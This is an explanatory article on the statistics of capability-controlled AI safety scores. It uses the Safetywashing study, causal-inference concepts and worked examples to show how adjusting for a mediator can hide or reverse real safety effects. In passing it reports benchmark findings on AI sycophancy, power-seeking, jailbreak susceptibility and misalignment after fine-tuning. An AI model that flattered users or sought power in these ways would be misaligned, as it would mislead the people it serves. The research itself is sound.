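# Adjusting for a mediator: how capability controls can erase genuine safety gains

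## Capability-controlled safety scores and the objection to them

A capability-controlled safety score is a model's score on an AI safety benchmark minus the part that its general ability would predict. Researchers want such controls because language models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning often do better on safety tests too, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. But when greater ability itself makes a model behave more safely, the controls remove a real safety improvement from the score.

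In an invented example, a developer trains a chatbot with a new method. The old chatbot answers safely in 60 of 100 test cases, and the new one in 70. The new one is also better at mathematics and general knowledge. An analyst finds that, among several dozen other models, those as able as the old chatbot score 60 on average and those as able as the new one score 70. Both chatbots score exactly what their ability predicts, so adjusting for ability reduces the ten-point gain to zero.

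The adjustment subtracts the same amount however the gain came about, but whether the adjusted score of zero is right depends on the cause. If the test mostly rewards knowledge, and the new chatbot knows more facts but treats people just as the old one did, zero is about right. Alternatively, the new method may have made the chatbot better at working out what people mean, so it misleads or harms them less often. In that case, ten more cases in every hundred end safely, and the adjusted score shows none of that improvement.

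### How an analyst computes the adjusted score

The *capability score* is one number that summarizes a model's results on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Analysts usually compute it from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark does not count for more just because its results are more spread out. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to one. That sum, the first principal component, is the capability score. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above the mean on each scores about 1.4. With a dozen benchmarks, the weights differ, and a benchmark that correlates more strongly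 with the others gets a larger weight.

One number is a fair summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and they do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related technique, factor analysis, on 156 language models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

To get from there to a *residualized safety score*, the analyst fits a line that predicts the safety score *S* from the capability score *C* across a set of reference models, and subtracts the prediction:

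residualized safety score = *S* − (*a* + *bC*)

Here *a* is the safety score the line predicts at a capability score of zero, and *b* is how much the predicted safety score rises with each unit of capability. Suppose *a* = 60 and *b* = 5, and the old chatbot has a capability score of 0 and the new one a score of 2. The old chatbot's residual is then 60 − 60 = 0, and the new one's is 70 − (60 + 5 × 2) = 0.

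Researchers in image recognition were using a score of this kind before language models made the question pressing. A classifier that does well on a standard set of test photographs usually does well on a set collected differently, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defined "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy on the second set beyond what its accuracy on the first would predict. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set does not change effective robustness. A model trained on more data of the same kind makes fewer mistakes on the unfamiliar photographs, but its accuracy on the standard set predicts that improvement, so the measure excludes it by design. The 2020 paper also defined "relative robustness", which is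 the change an intervention makes in accuracy on the unfamiliar photographs, with no adjustment for accuracy on the standard set.

### The Safetywashing study

In safety research, an early form of the idea appears in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika urged researchers to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio", arguing that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Both later worked with Ren, Basart and colleagues on *Safetywashing* (2024), which tried to measure the problem. *Safetywashing* gave that name to the practice of passing off capability gains as safety gains, and asked which safety benchmarks make this easy.

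They tested 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion, on 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component of the results captured 70.8% of the variance, and each model's score on it served as its capability score. These scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For each safety benchmark, they computed a *capabilities correlation*, the rank correlation across models between the capability score and the safety score, with every safety score oriented so that higher is safer. Four of the results show how widely these correlations vary.

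| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as closely correlated with capability as those benchmarks are with each other. Ren and colleagues classed around half of the safety benchmarks they examined as highly correlated with capability. They noted that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test concern what it tends to do, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measurement.

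The MACHIAVELLI figure is uncertain because its sign differs between two versions of the study. In the conference version, which uses 22 chat models and a component that explains 71% of the variance, Ren and colleagues report MACHIAVELLI correlations of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55 and conclude that power-seeking falls as capability rises. In the 26-model version, the correlations for the same three measures are −46.1%, −49.9% and −53.0%. The sizes are so close that the most likely explanation is that the scores were reversed in one version, rather than a difference between the models. The sycophancy correlation is negative in both versions.

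Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations report their capabilities correlation and that benchmark designers look for safety properties that do not track capability. They also say developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made *differential safety progress*, meaning improvement beyond what general capability growth brings. These recommendations are more modest than subtracting capability from safety scores, and they never residualize a safety score themselves. They do discuss metrics that control for capability, but they object on practical grounds that such norms have been weak because later researchers ignore them. Early work on image corruption proposed such metrics, but follow-up work drifted back to measures that rise with capability.

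They prefer to build the control into the benchmark. Their example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 95.5%. Dropping the second term and taking the square root of what remains lowers the correlation to 20.1%. This removes accuracy by definition, without fitting a line or choosing reference models.

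In the conference version, Ren and colleagues call it "a good outcome" when a meaningful safety metric correlates highly with capability, since further scaling may then largely solve the problem. They encourage researchers to develop training methods that strengthen the correlation. Their main concern is where researchers should spend their time, which is a different question from how much safer a given model has become.

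### From a correlation to a subtraction

Even if a safety score correlates with capability across models, whether it makes sense to control for capability depends on what the analyst wants to know.

For some purposes, such as prediction, subtracting out capability requires no causal theory. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent-safety benchmark helps predict another after accounting for a model's general knowledge. They ranked the models, regressed each set of safety ranks on capability rank, and correlated the residuals. AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. When Wang and colleagues later compare developers whose models have similar capability scores, they write that "None of this is causal".

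Anyone who treats the residual as the part of the gain that came from safety work, and the rest as just capability, is assuming that the fitted line shows how capability affects the score. A correlation cannot establish that. Capability might make models behave better, it might raise the score without changing behaviour, or something else might raise both capability and the score.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the study on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter, shash42, soon raised the third possibility. More capable models may also have had more safety work done on them, shash42 wrote, because they came out later, and this could be why capability and safety correlate. The commenter added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with the right safety training. adamk, who co-wrote the study, agreed that nobody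 should infer causation from the correlations, which depend on the models and capability benchmarks in the sample. But adamk called them "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

shash42's point does more damage to residualized scores than to the study it was aimed at. Suppose capability had no effect on safety whatever, and newer models were safer only because developers had trained them harder for safety. Newer models would still be more capable, the line would still slope upward, and the subtraction would take away the work of the safety training. Effective robustness has a partial defence here, since its inventors fitted the baseline only to models without a robustness intervention. Among commercial chat models, nearly all of which have had some safety training, an analyst would struggle to find an equivalent.

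Such background differences can account for a surprising share of a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge and the success rate of attacks, meaning that higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after each model's average and each language's average were removed. So a model that is unusually knowledgeable in, say, German is not unusually hard to attack in German. But a model's average also reflects its overall capability, and if that capability is what makes the model safer, removing the average removes the effect in question. Working out whether this happened requires a few terms.

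### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In causal inference, the *treatment* is the change whose effect is being studied, such as a new training method, and the *outcome* is whatever it may affect. In a *causal diagram*, arrows run from causes to their effects. How an analyst should handle a third variable depends on its position in the diagram.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Wealthier people buy more vitamins and also get better medical care, so people who take vitamins may live longer even if the vitamins do nothing. To learn what the vitamins do, researchers have to compare people of similar wealth.

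A *mediator* is a variable that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome. For example, a running programme lowers blood pressure partly because runners lose weight. Weight is the mediator, so comparing runners with non-runners who end up at the same weight leaves out the reduction in blood pressure that came from weight loss.

A *collider* is a variable with two causes, which become associated when the analyst holds the variable fixed. For example, good food and a good location can each help a restaurant survive. The two may be unrelated across all restaurants, but looking only at survivors creates an association between them, so a restaurant that has lasted twenty years on a terrible street probably has good food.

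Suppose the running programme lowers blood pressure by 10 points in total. This is its *total effect*. If 6 of those points come through weight loss, they are the *indirect effect*. The other 4, perhaps from more flexible arteries, are the *direct effect*, which means only that they do not come through weight loss. A doctor deciding whether to recommend running needs the total effect, while a physiologist studying arteries may want the direct effect. The exact quantity a study is meant to estimate is its *estimand*. *Overadjustment bias* is the error of controlling for weight, or a stand-in for it, when the estimand is the total effect, and so reporting 4 points instead of 10.

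AI researchers often call any capability difference that gets in the way a "confound", but differences that existed before the treatment need different handling from those the treatment caused. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much usefulness a model loses to safety training in different languages. A model may already be weak in some language, so the study compares each safety-trained model with a counterpart that never had the training. Because the weakness came before the treatment, it cannot be a mediator, and removing it does not hide any of the training's effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recalling facts or resisting a misleading user, which raises its measured misalignment even if its disposition has not changed. The paper calls this a "capability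 confound" and flags any fall in capability of more than 5 percentage points, but the fall is a mediator because the fine-tuning caused it. The precaution is sensible for the paper's purpose, which is to measure disposition, a direct effect, but it would be a mistake for someone who wanted to know how much worse the fine-tuned model now behaves.

### The objection

The objection to capability-controlled safety scores is that they can leave out part of a training method's effect on safety. If the method makes a model more capable, and greater capability makes the model behave more safely, then part of that effect comes through capability. Subtracting the safety score that capability predicts removes this part, so the residualized score doesn't measure how much safer the method made the model.

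The mediator objection applies a standard rule of causal inference to safety benchmarks: an analyst who wants to estimate a total effect should not control for a mediator. It differs from shash42's complaint, which concerned a common cause. Addressing that complaint would mean controlling for more variables, such as safety training, whereas addressing the mediator objection means controlling for fewer.

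The mistake is easier to see outside safety. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a large human study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which larger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared after adjusting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Messages that wander off topic change fewer minds, so the adjustment shows how the larger models persuaded people better, not that they were hardly more persuasive.

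The same arithmetic can hide a loss. In the study by Ren and colleagues, sycophancy gets worse with capability, so the line slopes down. If it falls by 5 points per unit of capability, a new chatbot that drops from 60 to 50 while gaining two units lands on the line, and its residual is zero. The new chatbot flatters its users more than the old one did, but the adjusted score doesn't show it.

When safety scores barely change with capability, there is little to subtract and so little to dispute. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models make unsafe choices when they have the means, found that this tendency was largely unrelated to the models' ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, as that benchmark grades it, and 0.09 points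 lower on average safety. The dispute is over benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and ETHICS, where safety scores rise steeply with capability and the subtraction is large. There, the objection depends on the premise that more capable models behave better as well as giving better answers.

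## How the adjustment subtracts a real gain

If greater capability makes models behave better, an analyst can calculate how much of a training method's benefit a capability control removes. The calculation has to use hypothetical models, because nobody knows the true effect for real ones in advance.

Imagine a large collection of chat models. Developers have trained half of them, picked at random, with a new method, and the other half without it. Let *T* be 1 for a model that had the new training and 0 for a model that did not. Two equations produce every model's capability score *C* and safety score *S*:

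*C* = 2*T* + noise

*S* = 60 + 4*T* + 5*C* + noise

The noise in capability has mean 0 and variance 1, so models with the same training still differ in ability. The noise in safety stands for everything else that affects the score, and it is unrelated to *T* and *C*.

The average untrained model has a capability score of 0 and a safety score of 60. The average trained model has a capability score of 2 and a safety score of 60 + 4 + 5 × 2 = 74. The method's total effect is therefore 14 points, or 14 more safe endings in every 100 test cases. Because the developers picked the models at random, there are no confounders, and an analyst needs only the difference between the two averages to measure this effect.

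Four of the 14 points are the direct effect. Perhaps the method includes practice in refusing dangerous requests, which helps a model of any ability. The other ten are the indirect effect. The method raises capability by 2 units, perhaps by teaching models to work out what people mean, and each unit adds 5 points of safety.

### Comparing models of equal capability

Many analysts would put both *T* and *C* into a regression, which finds the weights on the two variables that best predict *S*. With enough models, the regression recovers the weights that produced the scores, 4 for training and 5 for capability. An analyst who treats the weight on training as the method's effect will report a gain of 4 points when the gain was 14.

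The adjustment removes the other ten points by comparing models with the same capability score. Among models with a score of 1, the trained ones average 60 + 4 + 5 = 69 on safety and the untrained ones average 65, a difference of 4. But a trained model with that score is one standard deviation below its group's average capability, while an untrained model with that score is one standard deviation above its own group's average. The adjustment therefore compares below-average trained models with above-average untrained ones, making the two sides equal in capability even though the training improved it.

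Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) named this error overadjustment bias in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*. Their definition covers any way of controlling for the mediator, including regression, splitting the data into groups and leaving some of the data out. An analyst who avoids regression and instead pairs trained and untrained models of equal capability also gets 4. Testing more models would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias, which Schisterman and colleagues point out would remain even in an infinite sample.

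The 4 is the correct figure for how much safer the method would make a model whose capability stayed the same. Suppose a developer could get the same two units of capability by spending more on computing power. The average untrained model would then score 70, and the new method would beat that by 4 points. This difference is useful to a developer choosing between the method and the extra computing power. But a developer who wants to know how many more conversations will end safely if it adopts the method needs the 14.

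Epidemiologists call the 4 a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment when the mediator is set to a chosen value. In this example it is 4 at every level of capability, because the method adds the same amount to weak and strong models. According to Schisterman and colleagues, adjusting for a mediator can estimate such an effect correctly, but only with extra assumptions. For example, capability and safety must have no hidden common cause, and the capability score must be accurate.

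### Subtracting a fitted line

An analyst could instead residualize the safety scores, using one line for all the models, and then compare the trained models with the untrained ones. This gives a gap of 2 points instead of 4, even though it looks like another way of holding capability fixed.

The slope of the line is the covariance of safety and capability divided by the variance of capability. Both follow from the two equations:

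- Half the models have *T* = 1 and half have *T* = 0, so the variance of *T* is 0.25.
- The variance of capability is 2² × 0.25 + 1 = 2.
- The covariance of training and capability is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.
- The covariance of safety and capability is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 = 12.

The slope is therefore 12 / 2 = 6, although a unit of capability raises the safety score by only 5 points. The extra point comes from the direct effect of the new training, which adds 4 points to a model's safety score whatever its capability. More capable models are more likely to have had the training, and the line has no separate term for it, so the slope includes part of the direct effect.

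A fitted line always passes through the overall averages, which here are 1 for capability and 67 for safety, so the predicted safety score is 61 + 6*C*. The average untrained model scores 60, which is 1 point below its predicted 61, and the average trained model scores 74, which is 1 point above its predicted 73. After adjustment, the gap between them is 2 points.

The subtraction has removed all ten of the points that came through capability and two of the four that did not, leaving 2 of the original 14. Removing those two points is a separate error from overadjustment. Overadjustment alone would leave 4 points, which is the right answer for someone who wants the direct effect, but 2 is neither the direct effect nor the total effect.

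### The general formula

The same steps work for any numbers. Suppose the method raises capability by *k* units, each unit of capability adds *g* points of safety, and the direct effect is *d*. The total effect is *d* + *gk*. Let *R*² be the share of the variance in capability that training explains. In the example, the variance of capability is 2 and the difference in training contributes 1, so *R*² is 0.5.

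The slope of the line through all the models is *g* plus an extra amount, which is *d* times the covariance of training and capability divided by the variance of capability. That covariance is *k* times the variance of *T*, and *R*² is *k*² times the variance of *T* divided by the variance of capability. The extra amount therefore simplifies to *dR*²/*k*:

slope = *g* + *dR*²/*k*

With the numbers above, this is 5 + 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 6. The trained models are *k* units more capable, so the subtraction takes *k* times the slope from their lead:

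residual gap = (*d* + *gk*) − *k*(*g* + *dR*²/*k*) = *d*(1 − *R*²)

The gap in residualized scores no longer depends on *g*, the effect of capability on safety. The gap would be 2 whether a unit of capability raised safety by 5 points or 50.

The adjustment leaves the direct effect, shrunk by an amount that depends on which models the analyst included. If only a tenth of the models had the new training, *R*² would be about 0.26 and the residualized advantage about 2.9 points. The advantage would fall to 2 points if half the models had the training, even though the method itself was unchanged.

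The shrinkage is smaller when the models differ widely in capability for other reasons. If the noise in capability had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, training would explain only a tenth of the variance and the gap would be 3.6. A single training method would probably explain little of the variance in a collection as varied as the one Ren and colleagues tested. The adjustment would then remove little of the direct effect, but still all of the indirect effect.

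### Two ways to recover the direct effect

One remedy is to fit the line only to the untrained models, as the original work on effective robustness did with image classifiers. Since all of these models have *T* = 0, the direct effect cannot affect the slope. The line is then 60 + 5*C*, which predicts a score of 70 for the average trained model. Its actual score is 74, which is 4 higher.

The prediction of 70 assumes that the line stays straight well beyond most of the models used to fit it. Only about 2% of the untrained models are as capable as the average trained one. If the benefit of capability levels off above that point, the prediction is too high and the method looks worse than it is.

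The other remedy keeps all the models but also removes capability from the treatment variable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which shows that the weight on one variable in a multiple regression can also be found in two steps. The analyst predicts that variable from the other predictors, then regresses the outcome on the leftover part. The weight is the same whether or not the outcome is residualized too.

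In the example, predicting *T* from capability leaves a variance of 0.125, half of the original 0.25. The covariance between the residualized safety score and *T* is 0.5, whether or not the analyst also residualizes *T*. Dividing this covariance by the leftover variance gives the direct effect, 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. The usual procedure compares trained and untrained models on their residualized scores, which amounts to dividing by the full variance and gives 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Residualizing *T* alone would have given the direct effect, but the usual procedure residualizes only the safety score.

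### The same mistake in other fields

Researchers in several fields have used residuals as outcomes, believing this was equivalent to ordinary regression. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, complained that political scientists kept reinventing the procedure, and proved that it gives a different answer from a regression that includes all the variables. He credits Arthur Goldberger and D. B. Jochems with showing in 1961 that the procedure underestimates the effect in the simplest case. The two methods agree if the treatment is unrelated to the control variable or if the direct effect is zero. The formula gives the same exceptions, since *d*(1 − *R*²) equals *d* only when *R*² or *d* is zero.

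Accounting researchers have used residuals to measure quantities such as abnormal investment, which is investment beyond what a company's circumstances would predict. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, found significant bias in many of the settings they examined. The procedure distorts both the estimates and their standard errors, so researchers can miss real effects or report effects that do not exist.

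Masschelein's *Generated Independent*, a teaching page that draws on the accounting paper, simulates 1,000 observations of an outcome that depends on two correlated variables, each with a true effect of 1. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of one of them as 1.29, and the residual method gives 0.94. The residual estimate is 27% lower, close to the 25% that the formula predicts for variables correlated this strongly. It is nearer the true effect only because random noise pushed the ordinary estimate too high in this sample. Keeping the control variable in the second regression brings the estimate back to 1.29, and so does residualizing both the outcome and the treatment.

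The shrinkage toward zero is certain only if the treatment is the sole variable in the second step. When Masschelein adds another control to that step that is negatively correlated with both the treatment and the original control, the residual method overestimates the effect. Its estimates average 1.10 across 1,000 simulated datasets, compared with 1.02 for ordinary regression. An analyst who residualized safety scores on capability and then added release date or developer could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect.

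Ecologists have used the same procedure to compare groups of animals, for example on body condition. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* reports that 8% of the papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 did this. One of its objections is that the procedure uses the wrong slope. In the example, the procedure uses a slope of 6, where an ordinary regression would use 5.

Even with the right slope, a standard significance test on the residuals is unreliable. Delaney and Maxwell (1980), in *The Difference Between ANOVA of Residuals and ANCOVA*, showed that using the slope for the whole sample makes the test miss real differences too often, and that using the slope found within the groups produces too many false positives. An analyst who wants the direct effect and a sound test of it can get both by putting training and capability into one regression.

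### When the adjusted score has the wrong sign

So far, the method has had a direct effect of 4 on safety. The following results come from changing that number while keeping the method's effect on capability and capability's effect on safety the same.

| Direct effect | True total effect | Regression on training and capability | Gap in residualized scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
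| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 7 | −3 | −1.5 |

With a direct effect of zero, the whole gain comes through capability, and both adjustments report that nothing happened.

The direct effect could be −3 if the method made models slightly more willing to go along with harmful requests, while also making them much better at noticing when someone could get hurt. On balance, seven more cases in every hundred end safely, but the regression gives a loss of 3 points and the residualized scores a loss of 1.5. An analyst who took either as the total effect would advise the developer to drop a method that prevents harm.

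This reversal goes against the common assumption that overadjustment shrinks an estimate. Schisterman and colleagues wrote that controlling for a mediator will "typically" bias the estimate toward zero, and later papers repeated the point. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, argue that researchers have relied too much on this assumption. People tend to find a bias toward zero less troubling, so they may underrate the problem of overadjustment.

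If the effect through the mediator and the rest of the effect have the same sign, removing the mediated part brings the estimate closer to zero. If they have opposite signs, removing it reverses the sign of the estimate when the mediated part is larger in magnitude, and exaggerates the total effect when it is smaller. In the last row of the table, the mediated part is +10 and the rest is −3, so the sign reverses.

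Smit and colleagues use simulated data on education and breast cancer to show how adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate an effect. In their data, education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Overall, more education raises the risk by 2 percentage points. After adjustment for smoking, the estimate is 13 percentage points, because the adjustment removes the part of the effect that protects women.

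The equivalent in AI is safety training that makes a model less capable. Suppose a method has a direct effect of 8 points on safety but also lowers capability by 1 unit, which reduces safety by 5 points. The true gain is 3 points, but a regression that controls for capability gives 8, and the gap in residualized scores is 6.4. The control hides the harm the method did by making the model worse at understanding people, so the developer would think the safety gain was more than twice its true size. Controlling for capability therefore does not always make safety claims more cautious.

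### Obesity, diabetes and death

Studies of how much obesity raises the risk of death have long had a version of this problem. Obesity makes people more likely to develop diabetes and high blood pressure, and both conditions can kill. A study that compares obese and thinner people with the same blood pressure and diabetes status leaves out deaths that obesity caused through those conditions. One review judged 34 of 97 studies of weight and mortality to be "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

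Stokes and Preston (2016), in *How Dangerous Is Obesity?*, measured how much difference this makes. They used a national health survey of 13,134 Americans aged 50 to 74, of whom 2,827 died during follow-up. Weight often falls when people become ill, so they used each person's highest lifetime body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In their preferred analysis, which adjusted for age, sex, race, education and smoking, severely obese people with a BMI of 37.5 had a death rate 59% higher than people with a BMI of 22.5.

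When they also controlled for diabetes, the figure fell to 40%. For people with a BMI of 32.5, it fell from 23% to 14%. The share of deaths between the ages of 50 and 84 that they attributed to excess weight fell from 16.2% to 11.7%. Diabetes is a large part of how obesity kills, since about 75% of severely obese people develop it in their lifetime, compared with under 19% of people of normal weight.

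Like the 4 points in the invented example, the 40% may be the right figure for a different question, such as how dangerous severe obesity would still be if doctors could prevent diabetes altogether. If the extra assumptions hold, about two thirds of the added risk would remain. But a government estimating how many lives it could save by preventing obesity needs the 59%, because preventing obesity would also prevent much of the diabetes.

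The size of the change in an estimate does not show whether a control belongs in the analysis. When Stokes and Preston removed the adjustment for diabetes and stopped adjusting for smoking, the estimate fell from 59% to 40%, the same underestimate that adjusting for diabetes had produced. Smokers tend to be thinner and to die younger, so leaving smoking out makes obesity look less dangerous than it is. The two variables differ because obesity causes diabetes, whereas smoking affects both weight and the risk of death.

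## The Table 2 fallacy: capability's role depends on the question

Diabetes is a mediator in a study of obesity, but in a study of a diabetes drug, patients' earlier illness can be a confounder, because doctors prescribe stronger drugs to sicker people. Capability's role can change in the same way. It was a mediator in the 14-point example because the new training method raised it. But developers also decide what to do to a model partly based on how capable it already is, and an analyst who ignores capability in those cases gets the wrong answer.

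### Four treatments

Before controlling for capability, an analyst needs to know what the treatment is and whether the capability score dates from before or after it.

| Treatment | Capability before the treatment | Capability after the treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger pretraining run | None, since the model does not exist yet | Mediator |
| Safety fine-tuning of a fixed base model | Identical for two versions of one model; across many base models, a confounder or a way to gain precision | Mediator, if the fine-tuning changes it |
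| Reasoning training | Confounder if developers choose stronger models for it; otherwise a way to gain precision | Mediator, probably a large one |
| Upgrade from one release to the next | The old release's score, which is the starting point | Mediator |

Pretraining starts from random numbers and teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text. Any capability the model has afterwards came from the run, so it cannot confound the run's effect. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives an example of capability as a mediator. It studies language models that plan a robot's actions and finds that a model's safety rate is roughly the share of its plans that are feasible multiplied by a measure of its safety awareness. Across 18 open-source models, safety awareness improved only about 17% as fast with size as planning did, so the study attributes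 the larger models' safety gains mainly to better planning. For instance, if feasibility rises from 40% to 80% while safety awareness stays at 50%, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%. An analyst who compared large and small models with equal planning ability would remove nearly all of that gain.

Fine-tuning is different because it starts from an existing model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They compared 14 models fine-tuned for medicine with the general-purpose models those were built from, and found no significant overall safety benefit. Each pair shared a starting point, so capability before fine-tuning could not explain a difference between the two models. The same design works for safety fine-tuning.

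With many base models, the role of base capability depends on how developers chose which ones to fine-tune. If they gave more safety training to stronger models, base capability is a confounder. If they chose at random, the comparison is fair without controlling for base capability, but doing so can still make it more precise. Suppose each unit of base capability adds 5 points of safety, base capability has a variance of 1, and everything else contributes a variance of 9. With 20 fine-tuned models and 20 others, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Controlling for base capability lowers it to about 0.95.

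Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. It also starts from an existing model, so the same applies to a capability score taken before the training. But its main purpose is to raise capability, so a score taken afterwards is a mediator.

An upgrade combines all of these treatments. On *HEARSAYBENCH*, moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raises capability by 0.61 points and average safety by 0.11. For a customer deciding whether to switch, capability is a mediator, so the safety gain is the full 0.11 with no adjustment. Someone else may want to know how much the safety team contributed to the newer model. The treatment is then the team's work, and much of the model's capability came from pretraining, before most of that work began. That capability may have influenced how much safety training the model received, which would make it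 a confounder.

### Controls measured before and after the treatment

The usual rule is to control for relevant variables measured before the treatment and leave out those the treatment could have changed, since they may carry part of its effect. According to *Causal Inference* (2017), William Cochran in 1957 and Paul Rosenbaum in 1984 showed that treating the two kinds of variable alike generally biases the estimate. The textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* gives the example of a programme that improves parenting. Among families with the same parenting score after the programme, those that took part had weaker parenting skills to begin with.

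Rosenbaum did allow exceptions. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984), he wrote that a later measurement may be worth using when it can stand in for an important earlier one that nobody recorded. His example was using test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. He also allowed adjustment when the groups differ substantially on a later variable that the treatment was not expected to change much. In both cases he advised checking how the conclusion varies with the treatment's assumed effect on that variable.

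An outside analyst who has capability scores for finished models but not for their base models could use this approach. Suppose a regression that controls for finished capability estimates that safety fine-tuning adds 4 points and each unit of capability adds 5. If the fine-tuning did not change capability, its total effect is 4. If it lowered capability by 0.2 units, the total is 4 − 5 × 0.2 = 3, and if it raised capability by 0.2, the total is 5. When the plausible range is this narrow, the finished model's score is a reasonable substitute for the base model's. But if the fine-tuning could have raised capability by 2 units, the total could be as high as 14.

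The timing of a measurement does not settle the matter by itself. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, point out that a variable from before the treatment can be a bad control and one from after it can be harmless. They ask instead whether a set of controls blocks every misleading path between treatment and outcome while leaving the causal paths open. Their 18 small diagrams include several that apply to AI:

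- **A stand-in for the mediator.** A model's rating on a public leaderboard partly reflects its capability, so controlling for the rating removes part of the effect that comes through capability.
- **A cause of the mediator.** Base capability affects finished capability, but fine-tuning cannot change it retroactively. Controlling for it leaves the effect of the fine-tuning intact.
- **A harmless consequence.** Suppose a method raises the electricity bill, and the bill has no connection with safety except through the method. Controlling for the bill causes no bias, though it can make the estimate less precise.

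A bad control that precedes the treatment is harder to spot. Suppose wealthy developers are more likely both to adopt a new safety method and to build capable base models. Suppose also that well-filtered pretraining data makes models both more capable and better behaved. Base capability is then a collider, because wealth and data quality both affect it. Among equally capable base models, those from wealthy developers tend to have worse data, because the developers' wealth compensated for it. Controlling for base capability would therefore make the method look worse than it is.

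If base capability also affects safety directly, leaving it out would not solve the problem, because the models that received the method would have started with an advantage. Cinelli and colleagues call this "damned if you do, damned if you don't", and suggest estimating how strong the hidden influences would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians have disagreed about how much weight to give such cases. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote Rosenbaum's later view that in principle there is little or no reason to avoid adjusting for a variable that describes subjects before treatment. Controlling for base capability is still a sensible default for most comparisons of fine-tuning methods, because its effect on safety could be large and the collider problem requires hidden causes on both sides.

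### One regression, several kinds of effect

Capability's role depends on the treatment, so a regression that handles capability correctly for one treatment can give a misleading estimate for another. Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and report the regression results in Table 2, with one number for the main treatment and one for each control. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of interpreting all those numbers in the same way.

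Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. In their causal diagram, age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. Age and smoking are confounders for HIV, so the researchers put all three variables into one regression. The coefficients then have different meanings:

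- The coefficient for HIV is its total effect at a given age and level of smoking.
- The coefficient for smoking is a direct effect. It leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely.
- The coefficient for age is also a direct effect, and leaves out whatever age does through smoking and HIV.

If smoking raises the risk of HIV and HIV raises the risk of stroke, the estimate for smoking in this table is lower than its total effect on stroke risk, because including HIV is overadjustment when smoking is the treatment. To estimate the total effect, Westreich and Greenland would run another regression without HIV.

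Some coefficients can also be more trustworthy than others. Suppose something unmeasured affects both smoking and stroke but has no other link to HIV. The HIV coefficient, which the study was designed to estimate, is still correct because controlling for smoking blocks the path from the unmeasured cause to HIV. But the unmeasured cause biases the smoking coefficient. It also biases the age coefficient, because the model controls for smoking, which is a collider between age and the unmeasured cause.

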